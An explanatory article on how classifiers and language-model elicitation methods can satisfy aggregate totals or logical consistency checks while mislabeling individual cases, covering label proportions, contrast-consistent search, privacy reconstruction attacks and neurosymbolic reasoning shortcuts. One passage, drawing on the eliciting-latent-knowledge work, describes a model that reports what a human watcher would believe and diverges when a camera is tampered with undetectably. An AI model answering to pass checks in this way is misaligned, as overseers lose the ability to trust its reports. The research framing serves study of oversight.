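# Models That Match Aggregate Statistics While Getting Individual Cases Wrong

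## What a check on totals measures and what it misses

Developers usually train and test a classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories, on examples that each come with the right answer. In some fields they have only aggregate information, such as a total, a rate, or a rule that many answers must satisfy together. A model can match this information exactly and still get many individual cases wrong.

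Suppose five of a clinic's ten patients have a disease, and a classifier labels all the sick patients healthy and all the healthy patients sick. Its total of five cases is correct, but all ten diagnoses are wrong. Yu, Choromanski and colleagues (2014) discuss this extreme case, in which every group is half positive, in *On Learning from Label Proportions*. A classifier can then have zero error on the group shares and 100% error on the individuals, and they call it hopeless to recover the individual answers from the shares.

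An instance is one case that needs an answer, such as a patient, a document or a question. A labeling assigns one answer to every instance in a set. An aggregate constraint is a requirement on many answers taken together, for example that five of the ten be positive. A bag is a group of instances for which the training data give only the share of each answer, and learning from label proportions means training a classifier on bags to label individual instances. A consistent labeling is one that satisfies all the constraints imposed. *Rethinking Learning from Label Proportions via Moment Matching* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the set of consistent labelings for a single bag as every sequence of labels in which each class has its stated share. The ten patients have 252 such sequences, including the fully reversed one. One of the 252 is the intended labeling, which gives the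 right answer for each instance.

People sometimes work from aggregates because individual data is private. Votes are anonymous, so a political campaign that wants to predict individual preferences can learn only from district results. *Easy Learning from Label Proportions* (Busa-Fekete, Choi and colleagues, 2023) gives this as the standard example. It also describes Apple's reporting system for advertisers, which gives them responses to an advertisement only in groups, to obscure what any one person did. Another reason is that labeling every item by hand can be slow and expensive, notably in image analysis. Language models add a further difficulty, because no human can verify some of their answers. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) therefore replaced labels with the logical rule that a statement and its negation must have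 opposite truth values. For a similar reason, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) searched for sets of labels that are logically consistent and that a model can predict from one another.

Some people need only the total. Sebastiani (2018) observes in *Evaluation Measures for Quantification* that a researcher who classifies tweets about a candidate as friendly or hostile usually cares about the share of friendly ones and hardly at all about any particular tweet. Errors that cancel out do no harm to that researcher, but they matter when someone acts on the individual answers, by treating a patient or blocking a payment. *Optimal Learning from Label Proportions with General Loss Functions* (2025) stresses that the goal of learning from label proportions is a low error on individual labels, even though the learner receives only aggregate labels for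 groups of instances, called bags. For a fixed number of instances, larger bags carry less information about the individual labels.

### How errors cancel

The arithmetic behind the reversed bag is short. A false positive is a negative instance with a positive answer, and a false negative is a positive instance with a negative answer. Write FP and FN for the number of each, and TP for the number of positive instances that the model labels correctly. The model's total is TP + FP. The true total is TP + FN. Subtracting one from the other gives the error in the total, and adding up the mistakes gives the number of wrong answers:

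error in the total = FP − FN

wrong answers = FP + FN

Most classifiers keep the sum of false positives and false negatives low, whereas a good estimate of a class's rate needs only a small difference between the two counts. Sebastiani attributes to this contrast the development of quantification, the estimation of how common a class is, as a separate field from classification.

If a classifier's count of positives is off by 30, at least 30 of its answers are wrong, because the error in the count is the difference between the numbers of false positives and false negatives, which can't exceed their sum. An exact count shows that the two numbers are equal, but not how large they are. *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (dos Reis, de Sousa and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a toy classifier and 1,500 instances, of which 1,000 are positive. The classifier misses 170 positives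 and wrongly labels 170 negatives as positive. It therefore counts exactly 1,000 positives, although 340 of its answers are wrong and its accuracy is 77%.

How bad can things get when the total is exact? Let *n* be the number of instances and *p* the share that are truly positive. False negatives cannot outnumber the positive instances, of which there are *pn*, and false positives cannot outnumber the negative ones, of which there are (1 − *p*)*n*. Because the two counts are equal, neither can exceed the smaller of these limits. The wrong answers can therefore reach a share of

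2 · min(*p*, 1 − *p*)

of all instances and no more. At *p* = 0.5 this is 100%, the reversed bag. Yu and colleagues prove a matching result for bags in which most instances have the same label: if a share η of each bag belongs to the minority class, a classifier can match every bag's proportion perfectly and still misclassify a share 2η of its instances. When a bag contains only one class the bound falls to zero, and the proportion amounts to a label for every instance.

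The worst case may seem contrived, so it helps to know the average as well. Take all the labelings with exactly *pn* positive answers and draw one at random, each being equally likely. Every instance then has a probability *p* of receiving a positive answer, whatever the truth about it. Among the *pn* positive instances, a share 1 − *p* will on average get the wrong answer, which makes *p*(1 − *p*)*n* false negatives. Among the (1 − *p*)*n* negative instances a share *p* will get the wrong answer, which makes the same number of false positives. The average share of wrong answers is thus

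2*p*(1 − *p*).

| Share of instances that are positive | Most answers that can be wrong | Answers wrong on average | Positive instances found on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 40% | 32% | 20% |
| 10% | 20% | 18% | 10% |
| 1% | 2% | 1.98% | 1% |

All the rows assume an exact total. The averages are a baseline that shows how many answers would be wrong if they were assigned at random to match that total. They don't predict how a trained model will perform, because a trained model doesn't answer at random. For a half-positive set, random answers that match the total are no more accurate on average than coin flips. For the toy classifier of dos Reis and colleagues, the average would be about 667 wrong answers. The classifier got only 340 wrong because of whatever it learned about the instances, but the total doesn't show that improvement.

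Whether a total is exact also depends on the mix of positives and negatives in the sample. In the toy example, the classifier misses 17% of positives and wrongly accepts 34% of negatives, and these errors cancel out when positives are two thirds of the sample. With 500 positives and 1,000 negatives, the same classifier would miss 85 positives and wrongly accept 340 negatives, giving a total of 755 instead of 500. Dos Reis and colleagues show that this error grows linearly as the mix moves away from the point of balance. A standard correction would bring the 755 back to 500, but it requires the two error rates, which analysts normally estimate from instances with known labels. An overseer who has totals for several groups with different mixes can therefore catch errors that a single total would miss, but needs some individual answers to correct the count.

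### Rare events

The percentages in the bottom row of the table should not reassure readers. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) point out in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that many safety uses of language models involve searching for rare failures or threats among mostly harmless material. In one of their test settings, they train detectors on sequences of computer commands, 99% of which are safe.

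If 100 of 10,000 such sequences are malicious, a model could flag 100 harmless sequences, pass all 100 malicious ones, and still correctly put the rate of malicious sequences at 1%. Its accuracy would be 98%, because it made 200 mistakes in 10,000. A model that never flagged anything would have a higher accuracy of 99%, though its total of zero would look suspicious.

This is the worst case, but when malicious sequences are rare, the average case is nearly as bad. A model that flags 100 of the 10,000 sequences at random will catch, on average, only one of the 100 malicious ones. Someone who knew that the total was exact and the accuracy was 98% could work out the failure. An accuracy of 98% means 200 mistakes, and because the total is exact, half of them must be misses, so the model missed all 100 malicious sequences. At 99% accuracy, it would have missed 50. Hardly anyone reads an accuracy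 of 98% that way, and only someone who already has the right answer for each sequence can calculate the accuracy.

### The same gap under rules of consistency

Logical rules look stricter than a head count but leave a similar gap. In contrast-consistent search (CCS), Burns and colleagues write out a yes-or-no question once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and record the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing each version. They then fit a small classifier to those activations so that the two versions receive probabilities that add up to one and lie far from one half. This objective doesn't determine whether a high probability means that an answer is true or false. As with the reversed bag, a classifier that got every answer backwards would still meet the objective, because its probabilities would add up to one and be just as far from one half. In their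 evaluation, Burns and colleagues used the true labels to choose the more accurate of the two readings. They also describe how statements joined with "and" could, in principle, settle the choice without labels.

People's judgments can also be perfectly consistent but not much more accurate than guessing. Wen and colleagues asked five annotators to judge which of two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, was more likely the man's. The labels never broke the consistency rule, which was that nobody may rank A above B and also B above A. They were right on 60% of the test pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

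### Which consistent labeling does a learner pick?

Many labelings fit the constraints, and which one a trained model gives depends on the learner's inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the training signal equally well. Researchers disagree about which solutions this bias favors.

A model that matches the totals may also label individual cases as intended. Yu and colleagues prove that, under some assumptions about the bags (the groups of cases whose label proportions are known), a classifier that predicts the proportions well must also predict the individual labels well. Many methods assume that bags form at random, but Ma and colleagues caution that real bags rarely do. For language models, Wen and colleagues argue that a model has already learned concepts such as truthfulness and mathematical correctness in pretraining, so searching for coherent labels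 can bring them out. On two of their benchmarks, one for common misconceptions and one for solutions to school mathematics problems, this search did as well as training on the correct labels.

The learner may instead follow a salient feature, a property of the inputs that the model represents strongly and learns readily, whether or not anyone wanted it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy the CCS objective as well as truth does. In their experiments, the methods often picked up whatever was most prominent in the activations, such as the opinion of a fictional character mentioned in the prompt. Canavan and colleagues tested a wider range of techniques on data with such distractions and found that none performed reliably.

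A capable model might learn to give answers that depend on what the checks will accept rather than on the facts of each case. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a model trained on human judgments to answer questions about a room under camera surveillance. The model could learn to report what it has worked out about the room, or it could become a human simulator, which answers with whatever a person watching the footage would believe. As long as the people who supply the training answers make no mistakes, both kinds of model give the same answers in training and earn the same score. Christiano and colleagues consider it "not obvious which one gradient descent would find" (gradient descent is the standard procedure for training such models). The two models' answers differ once somebody tampers with the camera in a way that the person watching cannot detect.

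## How many labelings fit a given set of proportions

A learner's inductive bias matters only if more than one labeling fits the constraints. When the constraints are totals or shares, arithmetic gives the exact number of labelings that fit.

A bag of *k* instances with *c* positives admits every labeling that marks exactly *c* of its instances positive. The number of these labelings is the binomial coefficient, read "*k* choose *c*":

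C(*k*, *c*) = *k*! / (*c*! · (*k* − *c*)!)

Here *k*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *k*. For the clinic with five sick patients among ten, the formula gives the 252 labelings mentioned earlier. If two bags share no instances, any labeling of one can be combined with any labeling of the other, so we multiply their counts. Two such clinics together have 252 × 252 = 63,504 consistent labelings, and ten have about 10²⁴.

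Numbers this large are easier to compare in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If *N* labelings remain possible, log₂ *N* bits are undetermined. With no constraint, 100 instances have 2¹⁰⁰ labelings, so 100 bits are undetermined. The table shows the number of undetermined bits for 100 instances grouped in several ways.

| Bags and their counts | Consistent labelings | Undetermined bits |
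|---|---|---|
| One bag of 100, with 50 positives | about 10²⁹ | 96 |
| Ten bags of 10, with 5 positives each | about 10²⁴ | 80 |
| Fifty bags of 2, with 1 positive each | about 10¹⁵ | 50 |
| Ten bags of 10, with 1 positive each | 10¹⁰ | 33 |
| Five bags of 10 with 9 positives each, five with 1 each | 10¹⁰ | 33 |
| Five bags of 10 all positive, five all negative | 1 | 0 |

Knowing that 50 of 100 instances are positive removes fewer than four of the 100 bits needed to specify their labels. Dividing the instances into ten bags of ten, each half positive, and giving the proportion for each bag removes about 17 more. With the same 50 positives, bags that better separate positives from negatives leave far fewer labelings. If each bag has exactly one positive or exactly one negative, 10¹⁰ labelings remain, and if every bag is all positive or all negative, only the correct labeling remains.

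For a large bag of *n* items with a share *p* of positives, the number of undetermined bits is close to *n* · H(*p*), where H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). If an overseer knows that exactly 100 of 10,000 command sequences are malicious, that count removes more than nine tenths of the 10,000 bits, because nearly all the sequences must be harmless. About 803 bits remain, or some 10²⁴¹ labelings, and all of that uncertainty is about which 100 sequences are malicious.

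### The information in a count

A count over *k* instances can take only *k* + 1 values, from 0 to *k*. Erdős and Rényi (1963), in *On Two Problems of Information Theory*, conclude that it supplies at most log₂(*k* + 1) bits. This limit is about 3.5 bits for a bag of 10 instances and 6.7 bits for a bag of 100, so it less than doubles when the bag is ten times as large.

Ten separate bags of 10 can therefore supply at most 35 of the 100 bits. There are 11¹⁰ possible sets of counts, about 2.6 × 10¹⁰, and 2¹⁰⁰ possible labelings, so on average about 5 × 10¹⁹ labelings share each set.

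The limit applies to the average over all labelings, so a particular result can exceed it. A count of zero determines every label in its bag, and ten bags with one positive each remove 67 bits of uncertainty, which is more than the limit of 35. Such lopsided counts are rare if the labels behave like fair coin flips. A bag of ten would have exactly one positive about 1% of the time and exactly five about 25% of the time. In real data, lopsided counts are common when one class is rare or the people in a bag resemble each other.

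### Overlapping groups

When bags are disjoint, each instance contributes to only one count. Several labelings then fit any bag that contains both classes, so disjoint bags are guaranteed to determine every label only if each bag holds a single instance. Overlapping bags can determine every label with fewer counts than one per instance.

Erdős and Rényi study this as a puzzle about coins. Some of *n* coins are false and lighter than the rest, and both weights are known. A scale gives the total weight of any coins placed on it, so each weighing shows how many of them are false. The puzzle is to find the smallest number of weighings that will always identify every false coin.

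Four coins need three weighings. The first weighs coins 1, 2 and 3 together, the second coins 1, 3 and 4, and the third coins 1, 2 and 4. Coin 1 is in all three weighings and each other coin is in two, so the sum of the three counts of false coins is odd exactly when coin 1 is false. Suppose the counts are 2, 1 and 2. Their sum is 5, so coin 1 is false. It must be the only false coin in the second weighing, so coins 3 and 4 are genuine. The first weighing found two false coins, so the other is coin 2. All 16 possible labelings produce different triples of counts.

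The saving grows with *n*. For large *n*, Erdős and Rényi prove that any groups fixed in advance must number at least about

2*n* / log₂ *n*

to determine all *n* labels. The bound is twice what the limit of log₂(*k* + 1) bits per count suggests. The reason is that most labelings put a group's count near *k*/2, usually within a small multiple of √*k*. A count therefore distinguishes in practice between roughly √*k* results, which is worth half as many bits. Erdős and Rényi also show that groups drawn at random, with each instance having an even chance of inclusion, suffice once there are about 3.17*n* / log₂ *n* of them. Bshouty (2009), in *Optimal Algorithms for the Coin Weighing Problem with a Spring Scale*, credits Lindström and, independently, Cantor and Mills with explicit constructions that achieve the lower figure. For 10,000 instances it comes to about 1,500 counts, although the formula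 is accurate only in the limit.

Fewer counts are enough when positives are rare and the investigator can choose each group based on earlier results. A simple method starts from the total number of positives, splits the instances into halves, counts the positives in one half and subtracts to get the count for the other. The investigator then discards any half with no positives and splits the rest again. With *d* positives among *n* instances, this takes about *d* log₂(*n*/*d*) counts, or about 660 for 100 malicious sequences in 10,000. Bshouty's algorithm needs fewer because it counts carefully chosen unions of the halves instead of each half separately. The leading term in its number of counts is 2*d* log₂(*n*/*d*) / log₂ *d*, or about 200 in this example, though the smaller terms may add substantially to that at this size.

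Exact counts over freely chosen groups are therefore nearly as good as labels. Few overseers have such counts. Political campaigns and advertisers, for example, can't choose their groups.

Havaldar, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Label Proportions*, therefore look for the missing information in the features of the instances. They compare bag counts to parity checks, which record whether the sum of a group of digits in a message is odd or even so that a receiver can correct transmission errors. Their bags are disjoint, so each label enters only one check. They add more checks by assuming that instances with similar features tend to have the same label. Their method penalizes each labeling for the squared gap between each bag's sum and its known count, and for the squared difference between the labels of neighboring instances. From these penalties it estimates how likely each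 instance is to be positive, and it trains a neural network on the resulting provisional labels. The network's internal representation then provides a better measure of similarity for another round.

Havaldar and colleagues report improvements of up to 15% over earlier methods on standard tabular data and a significant drop in performance when they removed half of the neighbor constraints. The similarity assumption clearly helped on those data sets. But when every bag is half positive, it can't distinguish the intended labeling from its reverse, because swapping all the labels changes neither the bag sums nor the differences between neighbors.

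### Noisy counts

In practice, counts are often approximate, sometimes because the publisher adds noise to protect individuals. *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy* (Dinur and Nissim, 2003) studies how accurate a database's answers can be before that protection fails. It models the database as a string of *n* secret bits, one per person. A query names a subset of the people, and the answer is the sum of their bits, with some error. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains two ways to recover the bits, assuming the attacker knows everything about the people except those bits.

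In the exhaustive attack, the attacker asks about all 2ⁿ subsets and receives answers that are each off by at most α*n*. The attacker then takes any labeling whose own counts lie within α*n* of every answer. At least one exists, since the true bits qualify. Any labeling that qualifies is wrong about no more than 4α*n* people, for the following reason:

1. Suppose a labeling is wrong about more than 4α*n* people. Then it has either more than 2α*n* false negatives or more than 2α*n* false positives.
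2. Take whichever of these groups exceeds 2α*n*. The labeling errs in the same direction for everyone in it, so the errors cannot cancel, and its count for that group differs from the true count by more than 2α*n*.
3. The attacker asked about every subset, so one of the answers concerns exactly this group. The true count and the labeling's count both lie within α*n* of that answer, so they cannot differ by more than 2α*n*. This contradicts step 2.

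If every answer is accurate to within 5% of *n*, the attacker recovers at least 80% of the bits. By the same proof, a trained model that matched the approximate counts for every subset must be close to the intended labeling, however it arrived at its answers. A wrong labeling's errors cancel only in groups that contain both false positives and false negatives. But even for 100 people, the attack takes about 10³⁰ queries.

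The second attack queries random subsets, and the number of queries it needs is only proportional to *n*. The attacker uses linear programming, an efficient method for solving systems of linear constraints, to assign each person a number between 0 and 1 so that the sum for every queried subset is close enough to the answer. The attacker then rounds each number to guess that person's bit. With high probability, the number of wrong bits is at most a constant times (α*n*)², the square of the error in the answers. For 10,000 people and counts off by up to 10, this bound is on the order of 100 wrong bits. If the counts are off by up to 100, the bound is on the order of 10,000, the total number of people, so it guarantees nothing.

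The efficient attack therefore recovers nearly everyone's bit when errors are well below √*n* and fails when they are well above it. To withstand an attacker who can ask about every subset, the noise must grow in proportion to *n*. Cohen and colleagues add that the efficient attack still works if at least 75% of the answers have small errors, and a slower one works with 51%.

They also warn that preventing reconstruction does not ensure privacy. A database could answer every query using a random half of its records and scaling up the result. An attacker could then only guess about the people left out, but the answers could expose everyone in the sample. Differential privacy, a stricter standard, limits how much any one person's record can affect the published results. The US Census Bureau adopted it for data from the 2020 census after carrying out a large reconstruction of its own in 2018.

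Both attacks rely on overlapping subsets. Counts for disjoint bags form a histogram, which counts people in separate categories. Cohen and colleagues list histograms among the queries for which noise well below √*n* can give differential privacy. The reconstruction results therefore give little assurance that an overseer with one total for each district or clinic could recover individual labels, even if every total is exact.

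### Restricting the learner

The figures so far allow any label for each instance. But a classifier has to compute its labels from the features, using a rule from a family called its hypothesis class. A narrow hypothesis class cannot produce most of the labelings that fit the totals.

Suppose a model must label patients positive exactly when they are older than some cutoff age. For 100 patients of different ages, it can produce only 101 labelings, one for each place the cutoff can fall. Only one of these has 50 positives, so knowing that total narrows the possibilities from about 10²⁹ labelings to one. Whether that labeling is right depends on whether the disease follows age. If the 50 youngest patients are the sick ones, the labeling is wrong about all 100.

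The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures how rich a class is by the largest number *d* for which the class can give some set of *d* instances all 2ᵈ possible labelings. The age rule has dimension 1 because it can label a single patient either way, but it cannot label the younger of two patients positive and the older one negative. A linear classifier, which compares a weighted sum of the features with a cutoff, has a dimension one higher than the number of features.

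By a standard result, the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a class of VC dimension *d* can produce at most

(e*n*/*d*)ᵈ

labelings of *n* instances when *n* is at least *d*, where e ≈ 2.718. For 10,000 instances and *d* = 10, as with a linear classifier on nine features, this is about 2 × 10³⁴. Without the restriction there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ labelings, a number with more than 3,000 digits. The restriction reduces the undetermined bits from 10,000 to at most 114, before anyone has counted anything.

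Bag counts could plausibly supply 114 bits. Each bag of 100 instances supplies at most 6.7 bits, so 18 bags might be enough, and 10,000 instances make a hundred such bags. The counts could therefore single out one labeling, but this isn't guaranteed. Reversing the sign of every weight and the cutoff in a linear classifier reverses all its answers. When every bag is half positive, the reversed classifier fits the counts as well as the original, no matter how low the dimension or how many bags there are.

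A low dimension also makes success on the training bags more likely to carry over to new ones. Yu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a classifier's average error in predicting the proportions of new bags exceeds its error on the training bags by no more than ε, provided the number of training bags is at least

(64/ε²) · (2*d* ln(12*r*/ε) + ln(4/δ)),

where *r* is the size of each bag. Because *r* appears only inside a logarithm, larger bags raise the requirement slowly. With *d* = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula asks for about 940,000 bags of 10 or 1.2 million bags of 100. These numbers are sufficient but may be far more than necessary. The guarantee covers the proportions only.

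Neural networks with enough parameters can often fit any labels on their training data. A network that can do this for *n* instances can produce all 2ⁿ labelings of them, so its VC dimension is at least *n* and the Sauer–Shelah lemma excludes none of these labelings. The network can therefore produce every labeling that fits the totals, and the full binomial count applies, which is about 10²⁴ for ten half-positive bags of ten. The training procedure may still strongly favor some of these labelings over others.

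### Probabilities in place of labels

Many classifiers output a probability for each instance instead of a yes or no. Their predicted total for a bag is the sum of these probabilities, so they can match the true total in ways that a binomial coefficient doesn't count. In a bag of ten with five positives, any ten probabilities that add up to five will match. Nine of them can vary as long as the tenth can make up the difference while staying between 0 and 1.

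One of these solutions gives every instance its bag's average. If three of ten patients are sick, each patient receives a probability of 0.3. The predicted total is exactly right, but the predictions are useless for diagnosis because they don't distinguish one patient from another. If the classifier then assigns each patient the more likely label, it labels all ten healthy. Averaging all the labelings consistent with the total also gives 0.3 for each patient, since each is sick in 30% of them, so 0.3 is a reasonable answer for someone who knows only the total.

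Mann and McCallum (2007), in *Simple, Robust, Scalable Semi-supervised Learning via Expectation Regularization*, ran into this solution in practice. Their method trains a classifier on a few labeled examples and a large amount of unlabeled data, with help from a person's estimate of how common each class is. A designer might estimate, for instance, that students own 60% of the personal home pages at a university. Leaving aside a standard term that keeps the weights small, training maximizes

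log-likelihood of the labeled examples − λ · KL(*p̃* ‖ *p̂*).

Here *p̃* is the estimated distribution of classes and *p̂* is the model's average prediction over the unlabeled data. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum over classes of *p̃* log(*p̃*/*p̂*), which is zero when the two distributions are equal. Mann and McCallum set the weight λ to ten times the number of labeled examples.

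The penalty was meant partly to stop the model from giving almost every input the same label, a common failure in related methods. But the penalty depends only on the average prediction. In a task with three classes in shares of 50%, 35% and 15%, Mann and McCallum found that the model sometimes predicted exactly those probabilities for every instance. The penalty and its gradient are then both zero, so the penalty does not push the model away from these predictions. Every instance still receives the same label, because the first class is always the most likely.

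To remedy this, they made the predictions more peaked by raising each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is a "temperature", and rescaling the results to add up to one. At *T* = 0.5, shares of 50%, 35% and 15% become about 63%, 31% and 6%, so the constant prediction no longer matches the required average. Mann and McCallum write in the preprint that temperatures below one sharpen the predictions, but they report using *T* = 1 for two classes, which changes nothing, and *T* = 10 for more than two, which would flatten the predictions under their formula. The formula or the setting is probably misprinted.

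Constant solutions remain possible even with a sharpening temperature. At *T* = 0.5, a model that predicts about 42%, 35% and 23% for everyone will match the required shares after sharpening. Sharpening does magnify any differences between instances that the model has begun to learn. The labeled examples also discourage a constant prediction, because it gives each example's correct class a probability equal only to that class's overall share, and the likelihood rises if the model can tell the examples apart. Mann and McCallum report that adding the penalty improved accuracy throughout their experiments on five data sets, with as few as one labeled example per class, so the degenerate solution was an occasional problem.

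In *Generalized Expectation Criteria for Semi-Supervised Learning with Weakly Labeled Data*, Mann and McCallum (2010) distinguish matching a share overall from matching it case by case. They discuss an older method by Schapire and colleagues that fits the expected distribution separately for each example, and note that if this model matched the distribution exactly, it would assign every instance to the majority class.

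The 2007 paper also mentions a more direct way to discourage hedging, entropy regularization, which penalizes uncertain predictions. Used alone with few labels and much unlabeled data, it tends to produce a model that confidently gives everything the same label. Mann and McCallum suggest combining it with their own penalty, which penalizes that model for getting the class shares wrong, while entropy regularization penalizes a model that gives every instance the same hedged prediction. Only the consistent labelings, which are confident and have the right totals, fully satisfy both requirements, and there are still 10²⁹ of them for 100 unlabeled instances in two equal classes.

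## How many labelings fit a given set of logical rules

A rule can link several answers without determining any of them. The exclusive-or of two bits is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they are equal. Suppose a model reads pairs of handwritten bits, and a checker verifies only the exclusive-or of each pair. If the model reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0, it gets every bit wrong but passes every check, because equal bits stay equal and different bits stay different.

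The number of labelings that pass depends on how the checks overlap. If the checks fix the exclusive-or of each of 50 separate pairs, each pair has two possible readings, so 2⁵⁰ labelings of the 100 bits pass. CCS likewise checks each statement and its negation as a separate pair. If the checks cover all 4,950 possible pairs among the 100 bits, any one bit determines the rest, so only two labelings pass, the correct one and one that gets all 100 bits wrong. Choosing between them takes the answer to one yes-or-no question, whereas knowing only that half the bits are 1 leaves about 96 such questions open.

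### Reasoning shortcuts

Researchers often meet this problem in neurosymbolic systems, which combine a neural network with explicit logical rules. The network reads concepts from an input, such as the digits in an image, and the rules derive an output from the concepts, such as the digits' sum. Training usually uses labels for the outputs but not for the concepts. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines a reasoning shortcut as an assignment of concepts that gets the best possible training score on the outputs but doesn't match the true concepts.

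Their example is a car that must stop whenever there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that reports pedestrians as red lights will still stop the car every time it should. But if engineers reuse the network in an ambulance and add a rule that it may pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance may drive at pedestrians.

This happens because the rules are symmetric, so "pedestrian" and "red light" can be swapped without changing any output. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* that the outputs can be just as accurate with a shortcut as without one. The harm comes when someone reuses the concepts or relies on them to explain a decision.

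### Counting mappings as a constraint problem

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) treats the count as a constraint-satisfaction problem, which means finding values for several variables that obey a list of rules. It counts mappings, each of which assigns a concept to every kind of input. In the main example, a network must map images of 0, 1, 2 and 3 to those four digits, using each digit once. The only rules are that the digits assigned to 0 and 3 must add up to 3, and so must the digits assigned to 1 and 2.

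The network can read the images of 0 and 3 as 0 and 3, 3 and 0, 1 and 2, or 2 and 1. The other two images take the remaining digits in either order. This makes 4 × 2 = 8 mappings, of which seven are wrong and five misread every digit. Labeling the image of 1 reduces the eight mappings to two, because the second rule then determines the 2 and only the order of 0 and 3 remains open. Labeling the image of 0 as well leaves only the correct mapping.

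A simple test for a unique solution is to swap two values in a mapping that fits and see whether the result still fits. Takemura and colleagues prove that if the solution is unique and one-to-one, every such swap breaks a rule. But a mapping can pass this test without being the only solution. Suppose three symbols stand for 0, 1 and 2, and the rules say only that each is one more than the symbol before it, counting 0 as one more than 2. Swapping any two values breaks a rule, but 1, 2, 0 and 2, 0, 1 fit as well as 0, 1, 2 does.

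A reliable test therefore has to search for unintended mappings that also fit the rules, known as shortcuts. The paper's test confirms that the intended mapping obeys the rules, excludes it, and uses a logic solver to look for any other that fits. Checking a shortcut is quick, but proving that none exists can be very slow. Deciding whether there are none is coNP-complete, so in the worst case it is as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution. Counting the shortcuts is as hard as counting all the solutions of a formula.

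The search took about half a second or less on eight benchmark tasks, but it stopped after finding 10,000 shortcuts. The tasks whose names begin with MNIST use a standard set of handwritten digits.

| Task | Inputs to map | Shortcuts | Shortcuts that use each concept once |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 |
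| Kandinsky (visual logic) | 8 | at least 10,000 | 3,455 |
| CLE4EVR (visual logic) | 8 | at least 10,000 | 5,759 |
| BDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |
| SDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |

For the last four tasks, Takemura and colleagues used rules from only two to eight artificial examples, so a full training set might exclude many of these shortcuts.

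The tasks come from rsbench, a benchmark suite by Bortolotti and colleagues (2024) that has its own counting tool. The tool uses model counting, which counts the ways to make a logical formula true. According to Takemura and colleagues, the tool first lists every combination of true concepts. That is feasible for the 3,125 combinations in MNIST-Half but not for the 387 million in the full Kandinsky task.

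### When the network sees the whole input

The counts so far assume that the network reads each symbol on its own. A network that sees the whole input at once can read one symbol differently depending on the others, and many more mappings then fit. To count them, Marconato and colleagues group the possible combinations of concepts by the output they produce. A mapping fits every output if it sends each combination to some combination in the same group. A group of *m* combinations allows *m*ᵐ such mappings, and the total is the product over all outputs *y*:

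∏ *m*(*y*)^*m*(*y*)

Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, apply this formula to the parity of three bits, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Each parity has four combinations, so 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 mappings fit, and only one is right. Restricting the network reduces the number sharply:

| Restriction on the network | Mappings that fit |
|---|---|
| None | 65,536 |
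| Different combinations must get different readings | 576 |
| A separate reader for each bit, which sees only that bit | 4 |
| The same reader for every bit | 1 |

Requiring a second network to reconstruct the input from the concepts can encourage the model to give different inputs different readings. Each parity has four bit combinations, which can then be ordered in 4! = 24 ways, so there are 24 × 24 = 576 possible labelings. Separate readers can still reverse any two of the three bits without changing the parity. A shared reader that reversed one bit would reverse all three and change the parity, so it must read them correctly. With two bits, reversing both leaves the exclusive-or unchanged, so even a shared reader can get both wrong.

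For sums of two digits, with all 100 pairs in the training data, the formula gives about 5 × 10⁷⁸ mappings. If both digits share the same reader, again only the correct mapping remains, because two images of the same digit *c* must add up to 2*c*.

Marconato and colleagues tested three existing methods on the parity and addition tasks, using training data that covered every combination. For each method, they collected 30 models that fit the outputs almost perfectly. All the parity models and 83% to 100% of the addition models had learned shortcuts. None of the models learned shortcuts when the network had to read each symbol separately.

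According to Marconato and colleagues, the number of shortcuts depends on the rules, the combinations of concepts in the data, the training objective and the network's architecture.

### Correct sums from wrong digits

Even a shared reader can fail if the training data covers too few combinations. MNIST-EvenOdd uses only 16 of the 100 ordered pairs of digits, which give eight sums:

- 0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6 and 4 + 8
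- 1 + 5, 3 + 7, 1 + 9 and 3 + 9

Suppose the network reads 0 as *a*. To get the even sums right, it must read 6 as 6 − *a*, 4 as 4 + *a*, 8 as 8 − *a* and 2 as 2 + *a*. These are all digits when *a* is a whole number from 0 to 5, which gives six readings of the even digits. The odd digits also have six, so 36 mappings fit, including the right one and the 35 shortcuts in the table. Of these mappings, 25 misread all ten digits. One of them swaps 0 with 5, 1 with 6, 2 with 7, 3 with 8 and 4 with 9, so it reads 4 + 8 as 9 + 3, which also equals 12.

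Marconato and colleagues trained networks with the three methods on this task and measured F1 scores, which combine how many instances of a class a model finds with how often it is right when it reports that class. Semantic Loss, which penalizes a network for breaking the rules, had the best score on the sums, 99.3 out of 100, but scored only 0.2 on the digits.

The gap was smaller on BDD-OIA, which uses real driving scenes. DeepProbLog, which uses probabilistic logic to derive its outputs from the rules, scored 71.4 on the driving actions and 39.4 on the concepts behind them.

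### Satisfying a rule trivially

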